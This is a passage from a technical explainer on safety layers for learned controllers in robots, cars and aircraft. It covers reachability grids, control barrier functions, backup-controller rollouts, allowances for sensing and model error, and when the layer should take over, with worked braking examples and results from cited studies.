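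Part of the delay is the time brake pressure takes to build up, which no software can change, but a faster monitor would shorten the rest. If computing took up 0.15 of the 0.2 seconds and engineers eliminated it, the limit with the weaker brakes would rise from 8.2 to 8.7 metres per second. With both improvements it would be almost 9.8.

The equation also assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in that time, the limit falls to 7.6. A monitor that checks only the state must always apply this lower limit, while one that checks each proposed action needs it only when the controller proposes to accelerate.

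### Computing the safe set on a grid

The most direct way to obtain an envelope is to calculate the largest safe set itself. Engineers divide each state variable into steps, which turns the space of possible states into a grid of cells. In the wall example, each cell stands for one combination of distance and speed. A program gives every cell x its present safety margin g(x), here the distance to the wall, and then repeatedly updates the cell's value V(x) using the rule

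V(x) = the smaller of g(x) and [max over actions u, min over disturbances d, of V(next state)]

V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if the controller always chooses the best action and disturbances such as wind always take their worst permitted value. The cell for 10 metres and 11 metres per second starts with a margin of 10. Its value drops below zero once the calculation extends far enough ahead to include the crash. When the values stop changing, the cells at zero or above make up the maximal robust safe set. This method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that expresses the same rule in continuous time.

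An exact solution gives up no safe states. A grid solution approaches the exact one as the cells shrink, but its boundary is slightly wrong at any finite cell size. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compared their program with a standard one on a two-vehicle chase with four state variables. With default settings, the region from which capture was unavoidable was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller in their program. They traced the difference to two numerical choices, including how to treat the edge of the grid. With the same choices in both programs, the difference fell to 0.6 per cent or less. A danger region that is too small makes the envelope too large, so a proof based on a grid solution requires bounding the numerical error and shrinking the envelope to allow for it.

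Grids are hard to use widely because their size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) stresses. With 51 steps per variable, two variables need 2,601 cells, four need 6.8 million and six need 17.6 billion. Ten variables, enough to describe a simple quadrotor, would need about 119 quadrillion cells. Storing one four-byte number for each cell would take roughly 480 petabytes.

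Faster hardware has helped within that limit. On a single workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen solved a three-variable problem with 51 steps per variable in 9 milliseconds, and the four-variable chase with 31 steps per variable in 16 milliseconds. Refining the chase to 51 steps raised the time to 222 milliseconds, which is too slow for most control loops. They write that "we only move the constants" of the exponential growth.

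Faster computation can enlarge the envelope of a small system. A safe set computed once before a mission has to allow for every wind or road surface the machine might meet. A layer that recomputes the set many times a second can use current conditions instead, if they are measured reliably.

### Writing the envelope as a formula

Control barrier functions replace the grid with a formula h(x) that falls to zero at the edge of a known safe set. The layer permits an action only if

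rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

where the constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. For the vehicle with guaranteed braking of 4 and no delay, a suitable formula is h = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the wall. Full braking keeps h constant, so an acceptable action always exists and the vehicle can never leave the set.

α affects capability even though it does not change which states are permitted. At 10 metres from the wall and 8 metres per second, h is 2. The vehicle may hold its speed if α is 4 per second, but must brake at 3 metres per second squared if α is 1 per second. A barrier function can therefore reduce performance both by excluding states and by forbidding actions in the states it includes.

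For harder machines, someone must find the formula and prove that an acceptable action exists everywhere inside the set. If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for the formula by sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high. The number of terms rises steeply with the number of variables, so engineers often settle for a simple shape that lies well inside the largest safe set.

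An envelope with a simple shape can exclude much of what a controller could safely do, even for a pendulum, which has only two variables and is about as easy as such problems get. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright despite a limited motor and a disturbing force. One of its comparison methods is a valid barrier function derived by hand, which allows the pendulum to pass through upright at up to about 0.98 radians per second. Under the same equations of motion, full motor effort can stop the pendulum before it passes 60 degrees from a speed of about 3.0 radians per second at upright, even against the worst permitted force. The hand-derived function therefore excludes about two-thirds of the usable speed at that point.

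### Simulating the backup controller

Grids and barrier functions both produce an explicit monitor, which compares the current state with a region that engineers worked out beforehand. An implicit monitor instead simulates the backup controller in each control cycle and uses the result to decide whether the state is safe. The rollout-based filter in the Safety Gymnasium experiments works this way.

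The simulation has to end somewhere the machine can stay safe, so engineers first prove that a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely from any state in a small base set. A state belongs to the envelope if the machine, simulated from that state, obeys every safety limit for T seconds and ends inside the base set. Hobbs and colleagues describe a base set for a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another. It consists of states in which the spacecraft has the right velocity for its position to coast around the other craft in a closed ellipse.

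The proof covers one state at a time, which is all the monitor needs. The computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables, and simulating ten takes only modestly more work than simulating three. But the simulated path must match the real one, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as T grows. A computer also checks the path only at separate instants, so a strict proof needs a small margin to cover the gaps between them.

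What the envelope leaves out depends on the backup controller and on what exactly the monitor simulates. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three designs that all used the same backup:

- *Model predictive shielding* simulates the main controller for one control cycle and the backup after that. If the simulation fails, the backup takes over.
- A *backup control barrier function* turns the simulated backup path into limits on the next action and picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one.
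- *Gatekeeper* tries many switching times. It accepts the main controller if there is any point, up to several seconds ahead, at which the backup could safely take over.

In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot into a side pocket. The backup barrier function left the main controller's command unchanged on 28.8 per cent of steps, and model predictive shielding did so on 55.3 per cent. Under both, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Gatekeeper left the command unchanged on 87.5 per cent of steps, and the robot got through. In a motorway simulation, all three designs completed the task, but only gatekeeper avoided an unnecessary lane change. The figures are averages over only five runs per scenario, but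 Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts.

The robot lost most of its capability in the corridor because two of the monitors checked only whether it could retreat almost immediately, even though retreating later was also safe. Gatekeeper does better, but it has to predict the main controller's behaviour for up to ten seconds, while model predictive shielding needs only the action already proposed. If a learned controller departs from its predicted behaviour during that time, the earlier check no longer applies. The safety layer is therefore less independent of the controller, which makes its proof harder to reuse.

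### A stronger backup controller

With an implicit monitor, improving the backup controller directly enlarges the envelope. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses this to avoid choosing between a simple backup that engineers can verify and a more capable one that they cannot.

They verify only that a simple linear controller keeps the machine inside the base set, a small region around a steady condition such as driving straight down the middle of a lane. Then they train a neural network to bring the machine into the base set from as many other states as possible. The reward is βᴺ for arriving safely after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero for failing, so the network learns to arrive quickly. At run time, the monitor simulates the network bringing the machine into the base set and the linear controller then taking over.

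The monitor checks the rescue it would perform from each particular state, so nobody has to prove anything about the network in general. A poor network therefore makes the envelope smaller but no less safe.

Yun and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that had to follow a winding path while staying within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. The path swung out to 2.5 metres, so the vehicle could not follow it exactly. Replacing a hand-designed backup with the trained one increased the measured size of the recoverable region from 0.23 to 0.33. They trained a new task controller with each safety layer, and its typical sideways error fell from 0.97 metres with the hand-designed backup to 0.53 metres with the trained one. Both versions stayed safe in all 10,000 test runs.

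The safety requirement accounts for part of that error. Over a full wave of the path, even a perfect tracker that never left the lane would have an error of about 0.35 metres. The hand-designed backup was therefore associated with roughly 0.62 metres of avoidable error, and the trained backup removed about 70 per cent of it. But with the trained backup, the typical speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 metres per second. Yun and colleagues explain that the task's reward gave more weight to sideways position.

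The result was similar for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to track a vertical loop without crossing a 3-metre ceiling, although the top of the loop was half a metre above that ceiling. The trained backup could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, where the layer matters most, the trained backup could recover from 69.3 per cent of states, up from 35.5 per cent. The typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres, again with no violations in either version.

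These experiments are good evidence that a weak backup can limit a learned controller, because the comparison changed only the backup. They also show that the approach scales. The time for the slowest part of each check grows with the cube of the number of state variables, and a decision for the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics card.

It is harder to say how much of the largest safe set remains unused. Yun and colleagues could compute this on a grid for the lane-keeping vehicle because it has only three state variables. With a longer simulation horizon than in the main tests, the trained backup recovered 98.18 per cent of the largest safe set in the slice they examined, at one fixed speed. There is no such figure for the quadrotor, because no grid can handle its ten variables.

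The guarantee applies to a machine that follows a known model exactly, without disturbances. In the braking example, the proof would hold for a vehicle whose brakes deliver precisely the modelled 5 metres per second squared. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work.

### Combining several backups on a real robot

A layer with more than one backup controller can also have a larger envelope, because a state is safe if any of the controllers can rescue the machine from it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a layer for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path.

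Before the robot drove, a program divided the possible sideways and heading errors into cells and proved which cells each backup could recover from. It did this separately for many narrow ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. While driving, the robot checks the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the cells that are safe for every curvature it is about to meet. The layer therefore does not have to restrict the robot on a gentle bend as much as it would before a hairpin.

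The second backup widened the envelope modestly. In simulations that matched the proof's model, the layer let the robot drift 0.44 metres from the path on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when the two backups were used separately. The robot stayed within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs. The run-time check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst in the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle, so it added almost nothing to the reaction delay.

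On the real robot, the same check failed. When Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for short periods, the robot strayed as far as 11 metres from the path. The model used in the proof left out wheel slip and motor delay. The monitor had been predicting one cycle ahead. Predicting 10 cycles ahead was enough for either backup alone, but with the two combined, the robot still left the permitted strip three times. Only predicting 15 cycles (0.75 seconds) ahead kept it within 1 metre of the path in every configuration, and it then strayed at most 0.7 metres.

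The layer with the wider envelope therefore needed the larger safety margin on hardware. The extra margin used up some of the space that the proofs had gained, and its size came from trial and error. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and motor delay in the advance calculations, which would replace the trial and error with a proof. In a final test, the layer supervised a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and this time the layer predicted 12 cycles ahead. In only three runs, the layer intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

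### Learning the safety value

For machines with dozens of state variables, researchers often train a neural network to approximate the value V(x) that a grid would compute. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation.

Oh and colleagues instead learn the value through a contest. One network controls the robot, another chooses disturbances to make it fail, and a third learns to estimate Q(x, u, d), the safety value after action u and disturbance d in state x. The training needs only a simulator, without explicit equations of motion. The layer then permits an action u if

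min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) never larger than r. It sets how much of the safety value the machine must keep from one step to the next.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with the exact V and Q, this rule protects the whole maximal robust safe set. The safest available action preserves a value of V(x) even against the worst disturbance, and V(x) is at least β(V(x)), so the layer always has an acceptable action. That action leads to another state in the set, where the same argument applies. Although the rule protects every state in the set, a strict β still forbids some safe actions.

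Oh and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply directly to the networks, because they only approximate V and Q. On the pendulum, the learned envelope nearly matched the one from a grid. Oh and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which a learned adversary pushed with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 16 per cent of trials without a safety layer and 38 per cent with a layer that switched to a learned backup at the last moment.

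The last-moment layer would have been the more permissive of the two if its safety value had been exact. With an approximate value, it often acted too late, and its abrupt switching kept the robot from making progress. Intervening earlier and more gently improved both safety and task performance. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, and a better adversary might find pushes that the trained one missed.

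Learning can also reduce the uncertainty that makes a cautious envelope necessary. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks to predict how a machine will respond. The networks disagree about states where the machine has collected too little data, and a learned safety filter keeps it away from those states as well as from dangerous ones. As the machine collects more data, the networks agree about more states and the filter becomes less restrictive. In two simulated tasks, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. It did not rule them out, and Eisele and colleagues note that safety in the model carries over to the real machine only where the model is accurate.

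### Why larger envelopes tend to have weaker proofs

The guarantees become narrower as the machines become more complex.

| Work | State variables | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly and Bayen | 2 to 4 | All states, against the worst permitted disturbance, as the grid becomes finer | Numerical error on the actual grid |
| Jäger and colleagues | 2, plus path curvature | Every cell that passed the advance check | Wheel slip and motor delay |
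| Yun and colleagues | 3 and 10 | Every state from which the simulated rescue succeeds | Disturbances and errors in the model |
| Oh and colleagues | 2 and 36 | The exact safety value | Errors in the networks that approximate it |

This pattern arises partly from finding a rescue and proving it in the same calculation, as a grid does for every state at once. Yun and colleagues separate the two tasks by using training to find the rescue, with no guarantee, and then checking it in a simulation. When the model of the machine is nearly exact, this largely removes the conflict between permissiveness and proof, even with ten variables.

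Uncertainty brings the conflict back. If the brakes may deliver anything between 4 and 5 metres per second squared, one simulated stop proves little, and the monitor has to cover every path the machine might take. Programs do this by enclosing all the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, and moving the shape forward in time. The shape never fits exactly, so each step adds states the machine could not reach, and the excess accumulates. Jäger and colleagues reduced this effect by splitting the states and curvatures into small cells, but the number of cells rises quickly with the number of variables. For a complex machine under large disturbances, none of these methods yet combines a strong proof with an envelope close to the largest safe set.

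A builder in that position can still avoid relying on a network's own estimate of safety, whose mistakes can let the machine crash. Oh and colleagues suggest adding a separate check to their method that simulates each rescue against the learned adversary at run time. This would catch many errors, but it would prove a rescue safe only if the adversary's disturbances were the worst possible.

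## Allow for errors in sensing and in the model

A proof that a vehicle can stop in time refers to its true position and speed, but the monitor has only estimates of them. The monitor's model of the vehicle can also be wrong, for instance when the brakes are weaker than modeled. To keep the guarantee, engineers must find a limit for each error and design the layer for the worst error within that limit. Each allowance removes states or actions from the envelope.

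### What a sensing error costs

In the earlier braking example, with guaranteed braking of 4 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the highest speed the layer can allow is the solution of

v²/8 + 0.2v = available distance

At 10 metres from the wall, the speed limit was about 8.2 metres per second when the position was known exactly. If the 10-metre reading may be up to 1.5 metres too long, the layer must use a distance of 8.5 metres, and the limit falls to about 7.5. If the reading may be up to 3 metres too long, it must use 7 metres, and the limit falls to about 6.7.

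The same error costs more when the vehicle is closer to the wall:

| Largest error in distance | Speed limit at a reading of 10 m | Speed limit at a reading of 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 7.5 m/s | 3.7 m/s |
| 3 m | 6.7 m/s | 2.1 m/s |

Halving the error from 3 metres to 1.5 raises the permitted speed by 11 per cent at 10 metres and by 75 per cent at 4 metres. The brakes, the backup controller and the strength of the proof stay the same. Better sensing therefore increases capability at the same level of assurance, especially for machines that work close to obstacles.

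The layer must lower its speed limit by the possible error in the speed reading. If the speedometer may read 0.5 metres per second too low, the layer with the 1.5-metre error must keep the reading at or below 7.0 metres per second instead of 7.5.

*Perception Simplex* (2022), which describes a safety layer for self-driving cars, requires a strict bound on how far the detector can overestimate the distance to an obstacle, because an overestimate could cause a collision. It allows underestimates, which make the car slower but cannot cause a collision with that obstacle.

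### Why errors grow during a rescue

Subtracting the error once is enough when the monitor only compares a distance with a limit. A monitor that simulates the backup controller needs a larger allowance, because the simulation starts from a slightly wrong state and the simulated and real paths can drift further apart. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, derive how much to allow. If the current estimate is wrong by at most δ, the gap after τ seconds of simulation is at most

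δ · exp((L + G·u) · τ)

Here u is the largest command the backup controller can give, and L and G measure how sharply the machine's equations of motion change from one state to the next. The monitor surrounds the simulated path with a tube of this radius. It accepts a state only if the whole tube stays within the safety limits and ends where the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that the real machine then stays safe, and that the backup's commands never exceed what the motors can deliver.

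With an exact estimate, a longer simulation enlarges the envelope because the backup has more time to reach safety, but with an uncertain estimate it also widens the tube, and the exponential makes the tube widen quickly during long rescues. A tighter formula exists for machines with linear equations. In one example, a body has to stay within 2 units of a centre point, and the initial estimate has a combined position and speed error of up to 0.2. After 2 seconds of simulation, even the tighter formula gives a tube radius of 0.48.

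The tube narrows again as the estimate improves. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that had to keep its rotation below 0.1 radians per second. They assumed an error bound that started at 0.02 and fell towards 0.003 as gyroscope readings accumulated. A standard filter that treated the estimate as exact let the spacecraft exceed the limit, while the filter with the tube kept the spacecraft within it. The proof assumes that the error bound holds and that the model of the spacecraft is exact, so it does not cover a faulty gyroscope or an unmodelled load.

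### When no single action suits every possible state

Sensing errors can also leave a layer without a good action to choose. If a drone flying towards a pillar could be slightly left or slightly right of its centre, it should veer left in one case and right in the other. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) presents a filter that looks for an action safe for every state the estimate allows. Close to the pillar, the only such action may be to slow down, or there may be none. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) therefore also confines the machine to the region where a safe action exists despite the estimation error.

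*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several filters on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres, using 1,000 flights per filter at each error level. Tripling the error raised the collision rate with a standard filter from 0.1 to 17.7 per cent. The filter that covers every possible state had no collisions, but the quadrotor ran out of time in 2 to 3 per cent of flights, and each decision took 45 milliseconds, compared with about half a millisecond for the standard filter.

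Rober and colleagues' own filter uses the worst possible state to calculate how the drone will drift, but the single best estimate to choose which way to steer, so it picks one side of the obstacle and keeps to it. At the higher error level, it had no collisions or timeouts, and the average flight took 4.58 seconds, against 4.50 with the standard filter. Allowing for the error therefore added less than 2 per cent to the flight time, but the test used a single small obstacle in open space, and a narrow gap would leave less room for a margin.

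This filter must choose an action before a quick calculation can show whether the proof covers that action, so it does not guarantee safety in advance. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network and has no formal guarantee. Rober and colleagues tried the faster version on a four-legged robot whose estimates of the distance it had walked were up to 18 per cent too low, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with a standard filter and in none of ten with theirs.

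### Choosing a margin for model error

Errors in the model need a margin as well, and *ConDR* (2026) shows the effects of a margin that is too small or too large. The method trains a neural network to approximate the safe set with a margin the designer chooses. In a simulated chase, the researchers made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same percentage, but left the original speeds in the filter's model. For each margin they tried, from 0 to 0.10, the collision rate held steady until the model error was about as large as the margin, and then rose.

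The overlap between the learned safe set and the true one fell roughly linearly as the margin grew. A designer who allows for a 10 per cent error when the real error is 2 per cent therefore gives up part of the envelope needlessly. Measuring the machine more accurately or buying a better sensor lets the designer safely choose a smaller margin. With a margin, the inequality that the proof requires failed in 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of checks, compared with 17 to 26 per cent without one, so the proof still did not hold for the network.

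### When the learned network is the best sensor

Engineers can often improve a monitor's information by buying a more accurate rangefinder, but improving it is harder when the best sensor is a neural network, as it often is in a self-driving car. If the monitor relies on the network's output and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor misses the pedestrian too. To avoid relying on the network, the monitor needs a simpler detector that engineers can verify, and the envelope then depends on what that detector is certain to find.

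Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned network. His example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a network to find the centre line in camera images. The proposed layer uses GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors to make separate estimates of the aircraft's position, and relies on the estimate with the highest confidence. If the aircraft may be straying, the layer can slow it before bringing it to a full stop. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

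For cars, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) analyses a simple detector based on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The detector compares neighbouring beams and reports an obstacle where the surface suddenly becomes steeper than the road. Because this is plain geometry, the researchers could prove how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. *Perception Simplex* converts the guaranteed detection distance D into a maximum safe speed:

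v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking rate and L the longest computing delay. This is the stopping equation from the wall example, solved for v. The layer has to apply the limit even on an apparently empty road, because, as *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) explains, it must assume that there is an obstacle just beyond the guaranteed distance.

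With the braking and delay from the wall example, a detection distance of 75 metres allows a speed of about 23.7 metres per second, or 85 kilometres per hour. By the rule of thumb in *Perception Simplex*, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth. The speed limit would then be about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour, even if the learned controller could drive well in haze.

The researchers checked the detector on 16 scenes of real driving data from Waymo. It passed an automatic test for 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 cases by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had found but split into pieces. They found no obstacle that it had missed. The scenes were all in clear weather, and the sample excludes objects too close for the main lidar.

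### How Synergistic Simplex combines two detectors

A verified detector of this kind finds objects but does not recognise lanes, so the safety layer may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary stops by letting the safety layer and the learned system exchange information.

When the verified detector finds an obstacle that the network missed, the layer sends the obstacle's location to the learned planner and asks for a new plan. The layer checks the new plan and brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. Bansal and colleagues prove that the resulting action is always safe if the check never accepts an unsafe action, a safe fallback is always available, and the detector is working in the conditions for which engineers verified it.

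The layer in turn uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. A second theorem shows that the car keeps its protection against missed obstacles as long as lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. In the test system, however, one network produces both outputs. If both fail together, the risk can be higher than if the layer had ignored the lanes, but not higher than with no layer. The layer must never use the output of a component that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

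Bansal and colleagues tested a safety layer with and without lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs per set-up. They made the learned controller behave as if it had missed a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a safety layer. With either version of the layer it never crashed, but it never finished the route either, because each run ended once the car had braked to a stop.

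The difference appeared when the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no direct danger. None of the cars crashed. The unprotected car finished all ten runs, in an average of 10.5 seconds. It finished one run with the original layer and seven when the layer had lane information. Those seven runs took 15.1 seconds on average, 44 per cent longer than without a layer. The unprotected car saved time partly by driving faster than the verified detector's range allows.

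The network in CARLA could not accept instructions to replan, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with a missed obstacle in its lane. Replanning helped when the planner began to change lanes before the layer had to brake. They have not tested both exchanges in one system. The guarantee also assumes the sensors work and obstacles are stationary, although it extends to vehicles moving away from the car.

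### Adjusting the threshold from observed errors

Each of these proofs needs an error bound that somebody can justify in advance. There may be no such bound for a network that judges safety from camera images. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, present a layer that measures its own errors and adjusts its threshold while the machine is running:

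1. A network predicts how safe the proposed action is.
2. After the machine has acted, the layer uses the next image to calculate a revised safety value. It records how far the prediction was too optimistic.
3. From the record, the layer takes a high percentile of these errors as its allowance.
4. It accepts the next proposal only if the predicted safety exceeds the basic threshold plus the allowance. Otherwise, a learned backup controller takes over.

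The percentile in step 3 is 1 − αₜ, and αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − err)

Here α is the error rate the designer will accept, λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts, and err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each excessive error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the layer stricter, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. The changes balance when one step in five has an excessive error.

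Huriot and colleagues prove that, over a long run, the proportion of excessive errors will be at most α. They call this a soft guarantee, and it is much weaker than a proof of safety on every run. At α = 0.2, about 200 excessive errors in 1,000 steps would satisfy it. Many might be harmless, but the theorem allows them to occur together just as the machine passes an obstacle. The theorem also measures errors against the network's own revised values, not real collisions, and nobody has verified the backup controller.

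In a simulation of a simple car viewed from above, the adaptive threshold reduced the car's performance only slightly. The car reached its goal five times in each of 16 runs, with or without random changes to its speed and steering. When both varied, the learned safety value was below the threshold for 3.4 steps per run with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. Runs with the adaptive threshold took about 2 per cent longer.

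Learned filters, fixed or adaptive, did less well on a harder Safety Gymnasium task that used camera images. Without a filter, the car reached an average of 5.92 goals in 1,000 steps, but spent 287 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. A fixed threshold reduced these to 1.16 goals and 140 unsafe steps. With the adaptive threshold, the car reached 1.32 goals with 44 unsafe steps at α = 0.4, and 0.80 goals with 20 unsafe steps at α = 0.1. Compared with the fixed threshold, the adaptive one greatly reduced unsafe steps at roughly the same capability, but it recovered almost none of the capability lost to filtering.

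*When World Models Lie* (2026) also adjusts a learned filter according to its recent prediction errors, and reports better safety than existing methods in simulation and on hardware. The method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee, according to the paper. Its statistical theorem assumes that the machine behaves in service as it did in the calibration data. The filter's interventions can break this assumption if those data contain no recovery manoeuvres.

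### Matching strictness to confidence in the controller

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, adjust the safety layer's strictness according to how reliable the learned controller is in the current situation. They start with a layer that is safe at every strictness setting as long as its model is correct. A second network scores how familiar the controller's sensor readings are. The layer is permissive when the readings look familiar and strict when they do not.

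Borquez and Fisac tested this in F1TENTH, a simulator for small autonomous race cars. In each step, the filter lets the car use up only a set fraction of the car's remaining safety clearance, from 0.08 at the strictest setting to 0.55 at the most permissive. The filter's model used a tyre friction of 1.05, and in half the tests they lowered the simulator's friction to 0.6 without changing the model. They ran each set-up for 60 laps on tracks with sharper corners than those used in training.

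| Filter | Crashes, correct model | Lap time, correct model | Crashes, low friction | Lap time, low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | No lap finished |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

As long as the model is correct, the adjusted filter has a full safety guarantee, because every setting it can choose is safe. In that case, its advantage over the strict filter is speed, with laps about 4 per cent faster. Most of the gap to the unfiltered car remained, although that car's time comes from only the 15 laps it finished.

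Once the friction drops, no setting of the filter guarantees safety. The adjusted filter can then match the strict one only if the controller's confidence is low wherever the filter's model is wrong. That happened in these tests, but the network that measures confidence cannot detect friction. Its score fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low friction also mattered most there. On an icy but familiar straight, the score would probably stay high and the filter would stay permissive.

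## Decide when the layer should take over

Once engineers have set the envelope and its error allowances, they must choose when the layer engages. A layer that engages early interrupts manoeuvres that the learned controller would have completed safely, but one that engages late may not leave the backup controller enough room to prevent a failure.

Both problems appear in the earlier braking example. At 10 metres per second, a controller trained with the vehicle's real brakes starts braking 10 metres from the wall. The layer must engage at 14.5 metres, because it relies only on the guaranteed braking and allows for its own delay. It therefore takes over on every full-speed approach, almost half a second before the controller would have braked. On a dry road, each of these takeovers is a nuisance engagement, meaning it was not needed to prevent a failure.

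If the engineers moved the threshold to 12 metres, a vehicle with good brakes would still stop just in time, but one whose brakes delivered only the guaranteed 4 metres per second squared would hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. A verified layer must engage no later than the last point from which the backup is proven to work. How much earlier it should engage depends on how often real danger occurs and how much harm a needless engagement does.

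### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose 1 approach in 10,000 is dangerous, and the layer engages on that one and on 0.5 per cent of the other 9,999. It then engages about 51 times, and about 50 of those engagements, or 98 per cent, are unnecessary. The share is this high, even though the layer stays off in 99.5 per cent of harmless approaches, because harmless approaches are so much more common than dangerous ones.

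More generally, let p be the fraction of approaches that are dangerous, d the fraction of dangerous approaches on which the layer engages, and f the fraction of harmless ones on which it engages. The share of engagements that are unnecessary is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

Cutting f from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent still leaves about five unnecessary engagements for each necessary one. For half of its engagements to be necessary, the layer can engage on only 1 in 10,000 harmless approaches.

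This share is a poor measure of lost capability. If each false alarm delays the vehicle by 3 seconds, 50 of them add 150 seconds over 10,000 approaches. At 11 seconds an approach, that is about 0.14 per cent of the total time. The loss is more serious if the false alarms cluster where the controller's skill matters most, such as in a racing car's fastest corners.

A threshold can be right even when most of its alarms are false. With 50 false alarms for each real one, engaging is still worthwhile if a failure is more than 50 times as bad as a needless engagement. A fatal crash is far worse than 50 delays of 3 seconds. The result changes if engaging is itself dangerous. If each false alarm caused a sudden stop on a busy road, with a 1-in-50 chance of an equally bad crash, the layer would cause as many crashes as it prevented.

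### The warnings that F-16 pilots ignored

False alarms can also lead the people operating a machine to ignore the layer or switch it off. The US Air Force had this problem with the F-16 fighter long before it fitted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which later saved the unconscious student pilot. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force's F-16s had 34 accidents in which a pilot flew a controllable aircraft into the ground, and 24 people died.

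The Air Force had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The systems often warned pilots too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why better timing could not solve this. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and then manoeuvre, so a pilot who is diving at a target and already plans to pull up hears it when nothing is wrong. A pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in another task may not respond at all. Extra training did not prevent these accidents, and pilots' total and recent flying experience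 did not influence the accident rate.

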